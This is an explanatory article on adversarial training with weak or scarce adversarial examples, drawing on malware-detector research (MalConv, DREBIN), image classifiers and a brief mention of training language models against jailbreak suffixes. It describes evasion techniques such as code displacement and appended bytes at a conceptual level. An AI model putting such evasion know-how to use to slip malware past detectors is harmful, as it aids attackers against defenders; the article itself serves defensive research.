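# Weak adversarial examples in adversarial training when few attacked examples can be made

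## Adversarial training and why attacked examples can be scarce

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters some of the inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, and the classifier then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Much of the early work used images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits this way, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

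Adversarial training needs a steady supply of attacked inputs. Attacked images are easy to make, because a computer can change pixels freely and the result is still an image. With malware (software written to do harm), or with prompts that a search algorithm has to optimise against a language model, a single attacked input can take minutes of computation. A defender may end up with only a few, and they may not be the most damaging ones an attacker could have made. How much robustness can a defender get from training on such examples?

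### An attack on a malware detector

MalConv is a detector, meaning a classifier that labels an input malicious or benign. It is a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a program's raw bytes and scores how malicious the program looks. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues attacked a copy of MalConv that had been trained on about 220,000 Windows programs and labelled 98.5% of unseen programs correctly. They used a technique called displacement, which moves a chunk of a malicious program's instructions elsewhere in the file and leaves behind a jump instruction that leads to it, so the program runs as before. The attack then fills the gap left by the chunk with instructions that do nothing when the program runs, choosing ones that push MalConv's score towards "benign". About 90% of the attacks on a set of 100 malicious programs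 succeeded.

Each program that got past the detector is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it, even though its true class stays the same. Getting past a detector this way is called evasion. Normally only malicious programs are disguised, since the author of a harmless program gains nothing by disguising it.

MalConv alone is an easier target than most commercial products, which combine several kinds of analysis. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading antivirus products it examined resisted evasive programs from a range of generators, while some other products on the scanning service VirusTotal missed many of them. The malware cases that NIST lists are also demonstrations by researchers, with no known real attacks.

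### The training objective

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of $n$ examples it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, written as a list of numbers, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The sum divided by $n$ is an average over all the examples. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The loss $L$ is large when the model is badly wrong. The attacker adds to each input a change $\delta_i$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most some small amount.

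The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which holds the attacked inputs fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on them. The two steps alternate because an example that fooled the model earlier in training may no longer fool it, so training keeps needing new attacked inputs.

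The formula has an attractive property. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, then no allowed change can fool the model on that input. But this holds only if the attack really found the maximum, or came close. For images, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely find anything much worse. A cheaper attempt at the same maximum is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ and stops:

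$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Most practical training also keeps some unmodified data in the mix, so that the model does not forget how to classify ordinary inputs. Lucas and colleagues write this version as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)} \lambda \max_{x'\in P(x)} L\big(f(x',\theta),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)$$

where $f$ is the detector, $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$, and $P(x)$ is the set of versions the attacker is able to produce. For a program, $P(x)$ holds the variants that still behave the same way. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.5. That value has no deep justification: Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a first guess, found that it worked well enough and did not explore further. (Their weight $\alpha$ multiplies the clean term instead of the attacked one, which makes no difference at 0.5.)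 In the malware experiments the even split took the form of batches of eight programs, four of them attacked.

The choice of $P(x)$ matters as much as the weight. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) cites earlier findings that undisciplined adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to other kinds of change, and argues for training only on the transformations the defender wants to resist.

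### Feature space and problem space

Attacked examples are scarce mainly because gradient steps produce a list of numbers, and it is often impossible to turn that list back into a working program.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the numbers that the model receives. A function $\varphi$ maps objects to their features, so a program $z$ has features $x=\varphi(z)$. For software, $\varphi$ usually has no inverse and no gradient.

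Their own target was DREBIN, a detector for Android apps. DREBIN turns an app into a long row of zeros and ones, each recording whether the app contains a certain permission, web address, component and so on. An attack in feature space may conclude that switching one zero to a one would make a malicious app look harmless. To carry this out, the attacker has to add the corresponding code to the app. The new code needs valid parameters and has to import whatever it depends on, and these additions switch on features that nobody asked for. If $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wanted and $T$ is the edit actually made to the program, the result is

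$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

with $\eta$ standing for the unwanted "side-effect" features. They can help the evasion or spoil it, and the attacker generally cannot work out which in advance.

MalConv, which takes a file's raw bytes as input, has a simpler version of the problem. Any list of byte values is a file, but changing a single byte at random may stop a program from running.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint that a real attack must meet. The attacker must have an automatic way to edit the program. The edited program must keep its original behaviour, which in practice means passing a set of tests. It must look plausible to a human analyst. The edit must also survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs. An evasive program can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists, but the existence of such a vector does not guarantee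 that a matching program can be made. When the attacker starts from the most damaging vector in feature space, converting it into a real program can only preserve the damage or reduce it. Working malware therefore tends to fall short of the theoretical optimum even without any attempt to save computing time.

Training on adversarial feature vectors without building the corresponding programs may add little robustness to realistic attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this on one malware detector, which classified 76.25% of inputs correctly under AIMED, an attack that generates realistic malware variants. Retraining on AIMED's own examples raised this accuracy to 95.24%, but retraining on feature vectors from PGD raised it only to 76.83%. Retraining on vectors from another feature-space attack slightly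 lowered accuracy, even when the vectors respected some validity rules. The test covers only one realistic attack and one detector, and the gap between feature-space and realistic attacks is not always so wide. Preliminary experiments in *PAD* (2023) found that side-effect features barely weakened attacks on a refined version of DREBIN's feature set.

### What one attacked program costs

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest figures for how long attacks take. They timed three attacks on MalConv-type detectors, allowing the first two up to 200 passes over each program. The success rates are for MalConv before any adversarial training, and the ranges cover file-growth limits of 1%, 3% and 5%.

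| Attack | What it does to the program | Average time per example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place randomisation (IPR) | Swaps instructions for equivalent ones | 908 seconds | 26% |
| Displacement (Disp) | Moves chunks of code and fills the gaps | 487 seconds | 78–99% |
| Kreuk | Appends bytes that never run | About 5 seconds | 65–95% |

The first two attacks are slow because they must analyse the program's underlying code, propose edits that preserve its behaviour and keep only those that help it evade detection. The slowest attack is also the least successful.

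Training multiplies the computing time because it needs many attacked programs. The most robust detector from the 2023 work was trained on a mixture of all three attacks, and Lucas and colleagues estimate that generating its training examples took about 15 million CPU-seconds, or 174 days on one processor. One pass through the data used 55,000 batches with four attacked programs in each, or 220,000 in all. That is about 68 seconds per program, so the estimate already reflects attacks that the researchers had cut short. At 908 seconds each, the programs would have taken around 200 million CPU-seconds, more than six years. The 2023 paper gives a figure of 31 years, based on an older and slower implementation of IPR. The 2023 team ran more than 140 attack processes at once on thirteen servers to complete the work. Testing also needs attacked programs, and in the earlier work it took an average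 of 17 days of computation per detector.

A larger budget does not always help, because some programs yield no attacked examples. Only 69,743 of the 111,395 malicious files in Lucas and colleagues' training data met the conditions for IPR and displacement, one of which was that standard software could disassemble the file. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) considers a harder situation, the first days of a new malware campaign, when a defender may have five samples of a family. Rullo ran eleven attacks against MalConv on five samples from each of 57 families. Nine attacks found no evasive variant for more than half of the samples, but one that shifts a program's sections to make room for new content failed on only 3.5%. A single attack on one family's five samples took between 7.5 and 153 minutes, and all eleven took nearly eleven hours. These times exclude any check that the variants still worked.

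Rullo also gives a formal reason why no attack can guarantee a result. Let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be the set of all working variants of a malicious program $m$, and let $\mathcal{E}(m,D)$ be the subset that a detector $D$ labels benign. This subset may be empty, in which case the detector is already safe on that program, but the program provides no adversarial examples for training. If it is not empty, the search may still run out of time, and we can't tell from a failed search which case applies. Rullo stopped the attacks after 15 or 80 steps, so some of the failures probably occurred even though an evasive variant existed.

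How scarce attacked examples are depends on how many are needed. Pierazzi and colleagues needed only a few minutes on average to disguise an Android app, and they produced thousands of them. That is fast for an attacker who wants one working app, but slow for a defender who needs hundreds of thousands of examples and has to make new ones as the detector changes.

### What makes an example weak

A weak adversarial example is an attacked input that is less damaging to a given model than the worst one the attacker could have made from the same original input. In the notation above, it is an $x'$ in $P(x)$ whose loss is below the inner maximum.

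Taken strictly, this definition covers nearly every adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst case. In practice, an example is called weak if a known attack on the same input does clearly more damage. Whether an attack produces weak examples also depends on the model. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case within the allowed perturbation. On a deep network, the same single step usually falls short. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

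The phrase "weak adversarial example" has no single established definition in the research literature. Papers use narrower terms that overlap with it:

- Lucas and colleagues write of "lower-effort" attacks, which make fewer passes over a program or change less of it.
- Image researchers contrast single-step with multi-step attacks, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, do in their survey.
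- A "universal" perturbation is one change applied to many inputs, so it is seldom the best change for any particular one of them.
- "Friendly" examples are attacked inputs that the model only just gets wrong, chosen on purpose in place of more damaging ones.

Some weak examples do not fool the model. When Lucas and colleagues capped their attacks at between one and ten passes, they trained on all the resulting examples, whether or not those examples evaded the detector.

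Real attackers often work at this level too. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### Fooling many inputs and fooling many models

An attack can work on several targets in two ways. First, a single change $\delta$ can cause errors when added to many inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which is called a universal perturbation. For malware, it might be a fixed block of bytes that an attacker pastes into every file. NIST mentions a universal attack that researchers found against a malware detector from the company Cylance. Second, several models can misclassify a single attacked input $x'$. An example that succeeds against a model it was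 not made for is said to transfer.

Adversarial examples may transfer between two models better in one direction than in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that 19.6% of the examples they made against an ordinary digit classifier fooled an adversarially trained one, while 40.9% of those made against the adversarially trained classifier fooled the ordinary one.

The two properties can also occur together, since universal perturbations for images often carry over to networks with other designs. With software, however, pasting the same code into two programs can produce different side-effect features in each, so the same problem-space change may alter the detector's input differently for each program.

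### Measuring robustness, and against whom

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. For a detector that outputs a score, this rate depends on the alarm threshold. Lucas and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of benign programs raise a false alarm, which on their test set means about 14 files out of 13,926. An attack succeeds if it pushes a malicious program's score below the threshold. They recompute the threshold for every detector and repeat each attack five times because the attacks are partly random. The 2024 paper reports robustness as a single figure, one minus the success rate of the most successful attack.

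The same threshold is used to measure ordinary performance. The true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate is the share of unmodified malware that the detector catches when it may wrongly flag one benign file in a thousand. The original MalConv scored 96.1%. The two measures should be read together because both depend on the threshold. In one of the 2023 experiments, training on heavily padded files cut the true positive rate from 96% to 17%. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold that let through files with much more suspicious scores, which also made evasion easier.

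Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, and either sends it inputs and observes the outputs, or builds a substitute model, attacks that, and relies on the attack transferring to the original. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features a detector uses but not its parameters. The attacks in the table above are all white-box.

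Test attacks also differ in how they relate to the training. Suppose a detector has trained on displacement examples that enlarge a file by at most 1%. Displacement with a 5% allowance is a stronger version of the same attack. Appending bytes to the end of the file is an unseen attack because it was not used in training, although it was less successful than displacement against the original MalConv. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it. For example, the attacker might notice that the detector has learned to discount blocks of filler instructions, and design a disguise that needs none.

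NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but an attack that uses a standard method is not adaptive just because the attacker knows all the parameters. Many published defences looked strong against standard methods and then failed. NIST cites one team that designed attacks for particular defences and got past thirteen of them.

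## Why a non-optimal adversarial example can still teach robustness

The training objective of Mądry and colleagues requires the worst allowed change to every input. A defender with only a handful of attacked programs cannot meet that requirement. The argument for training on weaker examples anyway has four steps.

1. A detector that has learned from unmodified data relies partly on features that are common in benign programs but that an attacker can easily add to malware.
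2. Training on an attacked program with its correct label changes the weights of the features that the attack used. The attack has to use those features, but it need not be the most damaging attack on that program.
3. The detector applies the same weights to every program, so a correction learned from one attacked program changes the scores of all programs with the same features.
4. The value of an attacked example therefore depends on the weakness it exposes. If many inputs share that weakness, an example can expose it without being the worst case for any of them.

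This argument is open to doubt because it is unclear how widely inputs and models share weaknesses in practice, and whether training removes a weakness or merely moves it elsewhere.

### A detector with four features to exploit

Suppose a detector scores a program by adding up one weight for each feature the program has, and labels it malicious if the score is above 0. An attacker can add features 1 to 4 without breaking the program, but may add only two of them. Their weights are −3, −2, −1 and −0.5, so each makes the program look more benign. Malware A scores 2.8 and already contains feature 1. Malware B scores 3 and malware C scores 2.5, and neither contains any of the four features.

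| Change to the program | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Add features 1 and 2 | 0.8 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Add features 2 and 3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Adding features 1 and 2 is the best attack on B and C, but it fails on A. A already has feature 1, so only adding feature 2 changes its score. The best attack on A adds features 2 and 3, and it barely evades the detector. A defender who adds features 1 and 2 to all three programs therefore gets a weak example from A, one that does not evade the detector.

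That failed attack still contributes to training. A common loss for a malicious program with score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. With this loss, one training step raises the weight of every feature in the program by an amount proportional to $1/(1+e^{s})$. This factor is 0.92 for the attacked version of C, 0.88 for B and 0.31 for A. The weak example from A therefore also raises the first two weights, by about a third as much as each of the other two examples.

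If training continues until the first two weights reach 0 and the other two stay the same, A's score rises to 5.8, because feature 1 no longer lowers it. The best remaining attack adds features 3 and 4, which lowers each program's score by 1.5, to 4.3, 1.5 and 1. The detector now catches all three programs under every allowed attack, even though A's worst case never appeared in training.

But training may well change the other two weights. Features 1 and 2 presumably had negative weights because benign programs tend to contain them. Suppose a benign program has all four features and a score of −3. Once the first two weights are 0, its score rises to 2 and the detector raises a false alarm. Training can fix this by changing the weights of features 3 and 4 to −2 each, which lowers the program's score to −0.5. An attacker can then add features 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. This leaves A at 1.8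 but lowers B to −1 and C to −1.5, so B and C evade the detector again.

A change that fools more programs can still miss the largest weight. Adding features 2 and 3 gets all three programs past the detector, since B lands on exactly 0, so it is the better universal attack if we count only successes. But if training removed only the weights on those two features, an attacker could add features 1 and 4 and bring B to −0.5 and C to −1.

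### How far models and inputs share weaknesses

A real detector has too many features to go through this way, so the amount of sharing has to be measured. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured it for pairs of models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). For a single input, they looked for many changes that each fool the first model and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so that none is a mixture of the others. They then counted how many also fool the second model.

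Their method rests on a small piece of geometry. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Consider orthogonal changes $r_1,\dots,r_k$, each of length 1, and require each to achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that fastest rise:

$$g^{\top} r_i \ge \alpha \,\lVert g\rVert_2 .$$

The largest possible number of such changes is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down (or the number of input dimensions, if that is smaller). So an attacker can choose from many separate directions if each is much less steep than the best one.

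On the MNIST handwritten digits, an average of 44 orthogonal changes per image fooled a simple fully connected network, and about 25 of them also fooled a deeper network. By the formula, 44 equally steep orthogonal changes can each raise the loss at no more than 15% of the fastest rate. In this sense they are weak, but they still cause errors. A random mixture of the changes also fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time.

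The overlap varies a lot. Only about 2 of 15 changes transferred between two convolutional networks, a design that suits images better. Tramèr and colleagues also tested neural networks on DREBIN Android data reduced to 1,000 features, of which at most ten could change. On average, they found 42 successful changes per app, each using different features, and 22 transferred. They did not check that every changed feature list still described malware, so a real attacker could probably use fewer.

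These counts concern one input at a time, but the four-step argument also needs weaknesses that many inputs share. A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues comes closer to showing these. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then, without using a model, shifted every digit in the direction from its own class's average towards the other. This cut the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. On the DREBIN data, the same method changed fewer than ten features per app on average, and accuracy fell from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. So a simple, model-independent change can work on many inputs and several kinds of model, much like features 1 and 2 in the example.

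Different models often share weaknesses, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample by altering two central pixels in each digit image so that the product of their values revealed the class. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model cannot. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks on one did not work on the other.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the sharing. Neural networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap. This is called superposition, and it means that a change aimed at one feature also disturbs others. Correlations in the training data influence which features overlap. In small networks built to test the idea, attacks transferred only 5% of the time when the input features were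 independent. The rate rose to 33% when features were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when the correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all its features apart, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The pattern was weaker but visible in image classifiers. The overlap between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89 in a heavily compressed network and 0.16 in one with as many dimensions as classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes, from experiments on toy models and one image network, that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Neither paper shows that superposition is the only cause.

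*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a theoretical version of the same point. If an example fools a mixture of substitute models, it can lose only a limited amount of its effect on new models. This bound is useful only if the new models are similar enough to the substitutes.

### Proofs that a one-step attack can be enough

Shared weaknesses make the argument plausible, but training on a weak attack must also remove them. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that it can, for simplified data and a two-layer network.

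In their model, each input is a combination of a few hidden features out of a large number $d$, plus noise. Write $k$ for the typical number of features present in one input, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. After ordinary training, many of the network's neurons have weights of roughly this form:

$$w_i \;\approx\; \underbrace{\Theta(1)\,M_j}_{\text{one real feature}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w^{*}_{j'}\,M_{j'}}_{\text{a faint mixture of all the others}}$$

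Here $M_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $w^*_j$ is how strongly that feature counts towards the correct label, and $\Theta$ means "of the order of". An ordinary input contains few features, so it barely activates the faint mixture, and the network classifies it well. An attacker can nudge all $d$ features slightly at once, and the tiny effects add up and change the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li show that, in their setting, a single direction for each class fools every ordinarily trained network on almost all inputs. This direction depends on the data and the label, but not on the particular network. When they then train on examples from the one-step fast gradient method, the network loses the faint mixture and becomes robust to every change of the same size, including those a much stronger attack would find. Only a small part of each neuron's weights has to change.

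*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) reaches a similar result with data that looks more like images. (Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both papers.) Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a faint one, such as texture. Small changes to the image can hide only the faint features. Ordinary training mostly picks up the faint features because there are more of them. Training on one-step adversarial examples suppresses the faint features and strengthens the strong ones.

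Allen-Zhu and Li hold that adversarial training mostly cleans up features the network already has, while Li and Li describe a shift from one kind of feature to another. But in both accounts, a single gradient step exposes enough of the flaw for training to correct it.

These proofs do not cover every weak example. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that with a poor attack algorithm, the network may learn to resist only that algorithm and may keep part of the faint mixture. A useful weak attack still has to point along the flaw. Both proofs also make fresh attacks against the current network at every training step, which a defender with a small fixed stock of attacked programs cannot do. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves a related result for attack text added to a prompt. For a simplified language model, training on suffixes of length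 about $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to preserve a robustness bound against suffixes of length $M$.

### Friendly adversarial training

If the worst case is unnecessary, a defender could choose milder examples on purpose even when stronger ones are available. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, tried this on images and called it friendly adversarial training. Among all allowed versions of an input that the model clearly gets wrong, they look for the one with the *smallest* loss:

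$$\tilde{x}_i=\arg\min_{\tilde{x}\in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon[x_i]} L\big(f(\tilde{x}),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\big(f(\tilde{x}),y_i\big)-\min_{y}L\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)\ge m$$

The set $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon[x_i]$ contains every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original at each pixel. The margin $m$ sets how much higher the model must score a wrong label than the correct one. In practice, Zhang and colleagues run the multi-step attack PGD and stop it as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or a few steps later.

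The justification for training on friendly examples is that an error counts as one error, however far the attacked input lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input, then even the mildest misclassified version, the friendly example, has enough loss to account for the error. Minimising the loss on friendly examples (plus the loss on unmodified data) therefore limits the share of inputs that any allowed attack can make the model misclassify, and this limit is tighter than the one from worst-case examples.

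Worst-case examples can also make training harder. Late in a PGD run, attacked images from one class can end up deep among the images of another, at least in the network's internal representation. A network trained on both sets then struggles to separate the classes.

On the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, the results for one large network were as follows. PGD-20 is a test attack with 20 steps.

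| Training method | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Friendly, $\varepsilon=8/255$ | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly, $\varepsilon=16/255$ | 87.0% | 49.9% |

The first row comes from another paper, and the first two rows differ very little in robustness. With TRADES, a stronger base method, the friendly version at 8/255 gained 1.7 points on unmodified images and lost 0.6 points under PGD-20. The safer conclusion is that the milder examples preserved robustness rather than improved it. When Zhang and colleagues varied how long the attack continued after the first error, robustness levelled off at about two extra steps while accuracy on unmodified images kept falling.

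This is good evidence that training does not need the worst case, but friendly examples are not weak in every respect. If the search never finds an error, it runs to the end and training uses the strongest example it found. The examples also get harder as the model improves, because PGD needs more steps to cause an error. A weak example made once, before training, stays the same as the model improves.

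### A bound for attacks not used in training

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers changes inside the set that the training attack searches. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask how much the loss can grow when the attacker can search a larger set.

Let $S(x)$ be the variants of an input that the training attack can reach, and let $T(x)$ be a larger set that contains all of $S(x)$. Write $R_S(f)$ and $R_T(f)$ for the average worst-case losses over the two sets. Split the model into two parts, $f=g\circ h$, where $h$ turns the input into internal features and $g$ turns those features into a prediction. The *variation* of $h$ over $T$ is the largest distance between the features of any two variants of the same input, averaged over inputs:

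$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The bound is

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

A change of one unit in the features moves the output of $g$ by at most $\sigma$, and a change of one unit in that output moves the loss by at most $\rho$. The unmodified input belongs to both sets, so the loss at the worst point of $S$ is at least the loss on the unmodified input. The gap in loss between the worst points of $T$ and $S$ is therefore at most the gap between the worst point of $T$ and the unmodified input, which is at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between their features.

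For the four-feature detector, let $h$ be the score itself and let $g$ leave it unchanged, so that $\sigma=1$. The logistic loss from before has $\rho=1$. The training set $S$ contains each program with and without features 1 and 2, and $T$ allows any two of the four features. When the weights are 0, 0, −1 and −0.5, the variation over $T$ is 1.5 and the average loss grows by only 0.13. When they are 0, 0, −2 and −2, the variation is 4 and the loss grows by 1.0. The bound is higher for the second detector, which is indeed riskier, but it is loose in both cases. Dai and colleagues say that their bounds can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

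A more serious difficulty is that the defender doesn't know $T$ and can only measure the variation over $S$. Dai and colleagues get around this with an *expansion function* $s$, which converts one into the other. It must satisfy $s(0)=0$ and

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)\le s\big(\mathcal{V}(h,S)\big)$$

for every $h$ that training could produce. Such a function does not always exist. In the four-feature example, both retrained detectors have zero variation over $S$, because features 1 and 2 no longer affect the score, but their variation over $T$ is 1.5 and 4. No function can turn 0 into both, and $s(0)$ has to be 0 anyway.

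Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists when $h$ is linear, its sensitivity to different input directions varies by at most a bounded ratio, and the training attack can move the input a little in any direction. They do not know whether one exists for neural networks in general, although their measurements on one image network fit a straight-line function. A universal change made of one fixed pair of features is a much narrower training attack, and the detector can become perfectly stable under it without giving the defender any guarantee about other changes.

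### When the unseen attack uses other features

Experiments by Dai and colleagues show how uneven the protection can be. They trained an image network on PGD attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255, then let the attacker choose, for each image, between the original attack and a new one. The last column shows the effect of penalizing variation over the training attack's own set.

| Attacks available to the attacker | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, with penalty |
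|---|---|---|
| Training attack only | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Also recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Pixel changes up to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Also small spatial distortions | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Recolouring did not strengthen the attack, while spatial distortions, which shift parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, removed almost all the robustness. The penalty recovered some of it, but accuracy on unmodified images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

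One reason may be that there are different kinds of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish examples that exploit brittle but predictive features of the data from those that do not, and argue that robustness tests should do the same. If they are right, a defender who trains on only one kind has no particular reason to expect protection against the other.

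Another reason is the large number of directions in which a network can go wrong. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, this set had about 3,060 effective dimensions. By the same measure, the real photographs of a class have about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust remained far from the dimension of real images. Making a network robust in a few dozen shared directions would leave most of that space open to attack. The dimension count probably overstates the danger for malware, though, because most directions there don't produce a working program.

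Adversarial training may also leave the shared weakness partly in place. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move an MNIST image to fool an ordinary network, and how much further to fool a second network too. The first distance averaged 1.64. The extra distance was 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained and 0.32 if it was undefended. Their attacks moved images by 5, so they could easily cross both networks' decision boundaries.

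### When the model learns the marks of the attack

A network can also satisfy the training objective by recognising the attack. This happens most clearly with single-step attacks on images. *SORA* (2026) describes *catastrophic overfitting*, in which robustness to PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to the fast gradient sign method used in training rises quickly. Anyone who tested only on the training attack would think training was going very well.

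*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently whenever it appears. On this account, the network learns to rely on trigger-like traces of the attack and neglects the image's informative features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) similarly found that after catastrophic overfitting, the model had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share.

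Whether the collapse happens can depend on the random starting point, so the same weak attack can teach a good deal of robustness or none. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one single-step recipe collapsed in one of three runs on CIFAR-10. The other two reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. This variation is a reason to be cautious about applying the proofs for two-layer networks directly to deep ones.

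The four-feature detector can fail in an equivalent way. Suppose only the attacked programs in the training set have both feature 1 and feature 2. A model that can learn combinations may treat the pair as a sign of malware and keep the separate weights of −3 and −2. It then catches every training example, but an attacker who adds features 1 and 3 instead brings B down to −1 and evades it. Benign programs with the pair would discourage this shortcut, because it would cause false alarms on them. For single-step attacks on images, adding random noise before the step can prevent the collapse, probably because it makes the traces of the attack less uniform.

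### When samples are few and the attack removes class information

Adversarial training can make a model less robust than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier and observes it in image networks. The problem arises when the training set is small and the attack is "directed", meaning that it weakens the information that identifies the class.

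In their linear model, only the first of $d$ input numbers says anything about the class. It equals $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attack moves the first number towards the boundary by up to $\varepsilon$, which is always too little to change the true class. With fewer examples than dimensions, the noise happens to separate the training examples too, so the classifier can fit them partly by memorising noise. After adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$, the weights stand in the ratio

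$$\text{weight on the signal} : \text{weight on the noise} \;=\; (r-2\varepsilon) : 2\tilde{\gamma}$$

where $\tilde{\gamma}$ depends on the noise in the training set and not on $\varepsilon$. For $r=12$, a budget of 4.5 cuts the relative weight on the signal to a quarter of what ordinary training gives. The attack has made the only useful feature look less useful, and the classifier relies more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this setting the error under attack rises steadily as the training budget grows.

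A model can misclassify an attacked input either because it already misclassifies the unmodified input or because the attack changes its answer. Adversarial training reduces the second kind of error, but it can add more errors of the first kind than it removes of the second.

In an experiment on telling water birds from land birds, the attacker could darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training raised the error under attack with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attack blurred the bird instead, adversarial training raised the error with 20 images and lowered it with 50. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment, where the attacker covered a 2-by-2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image.
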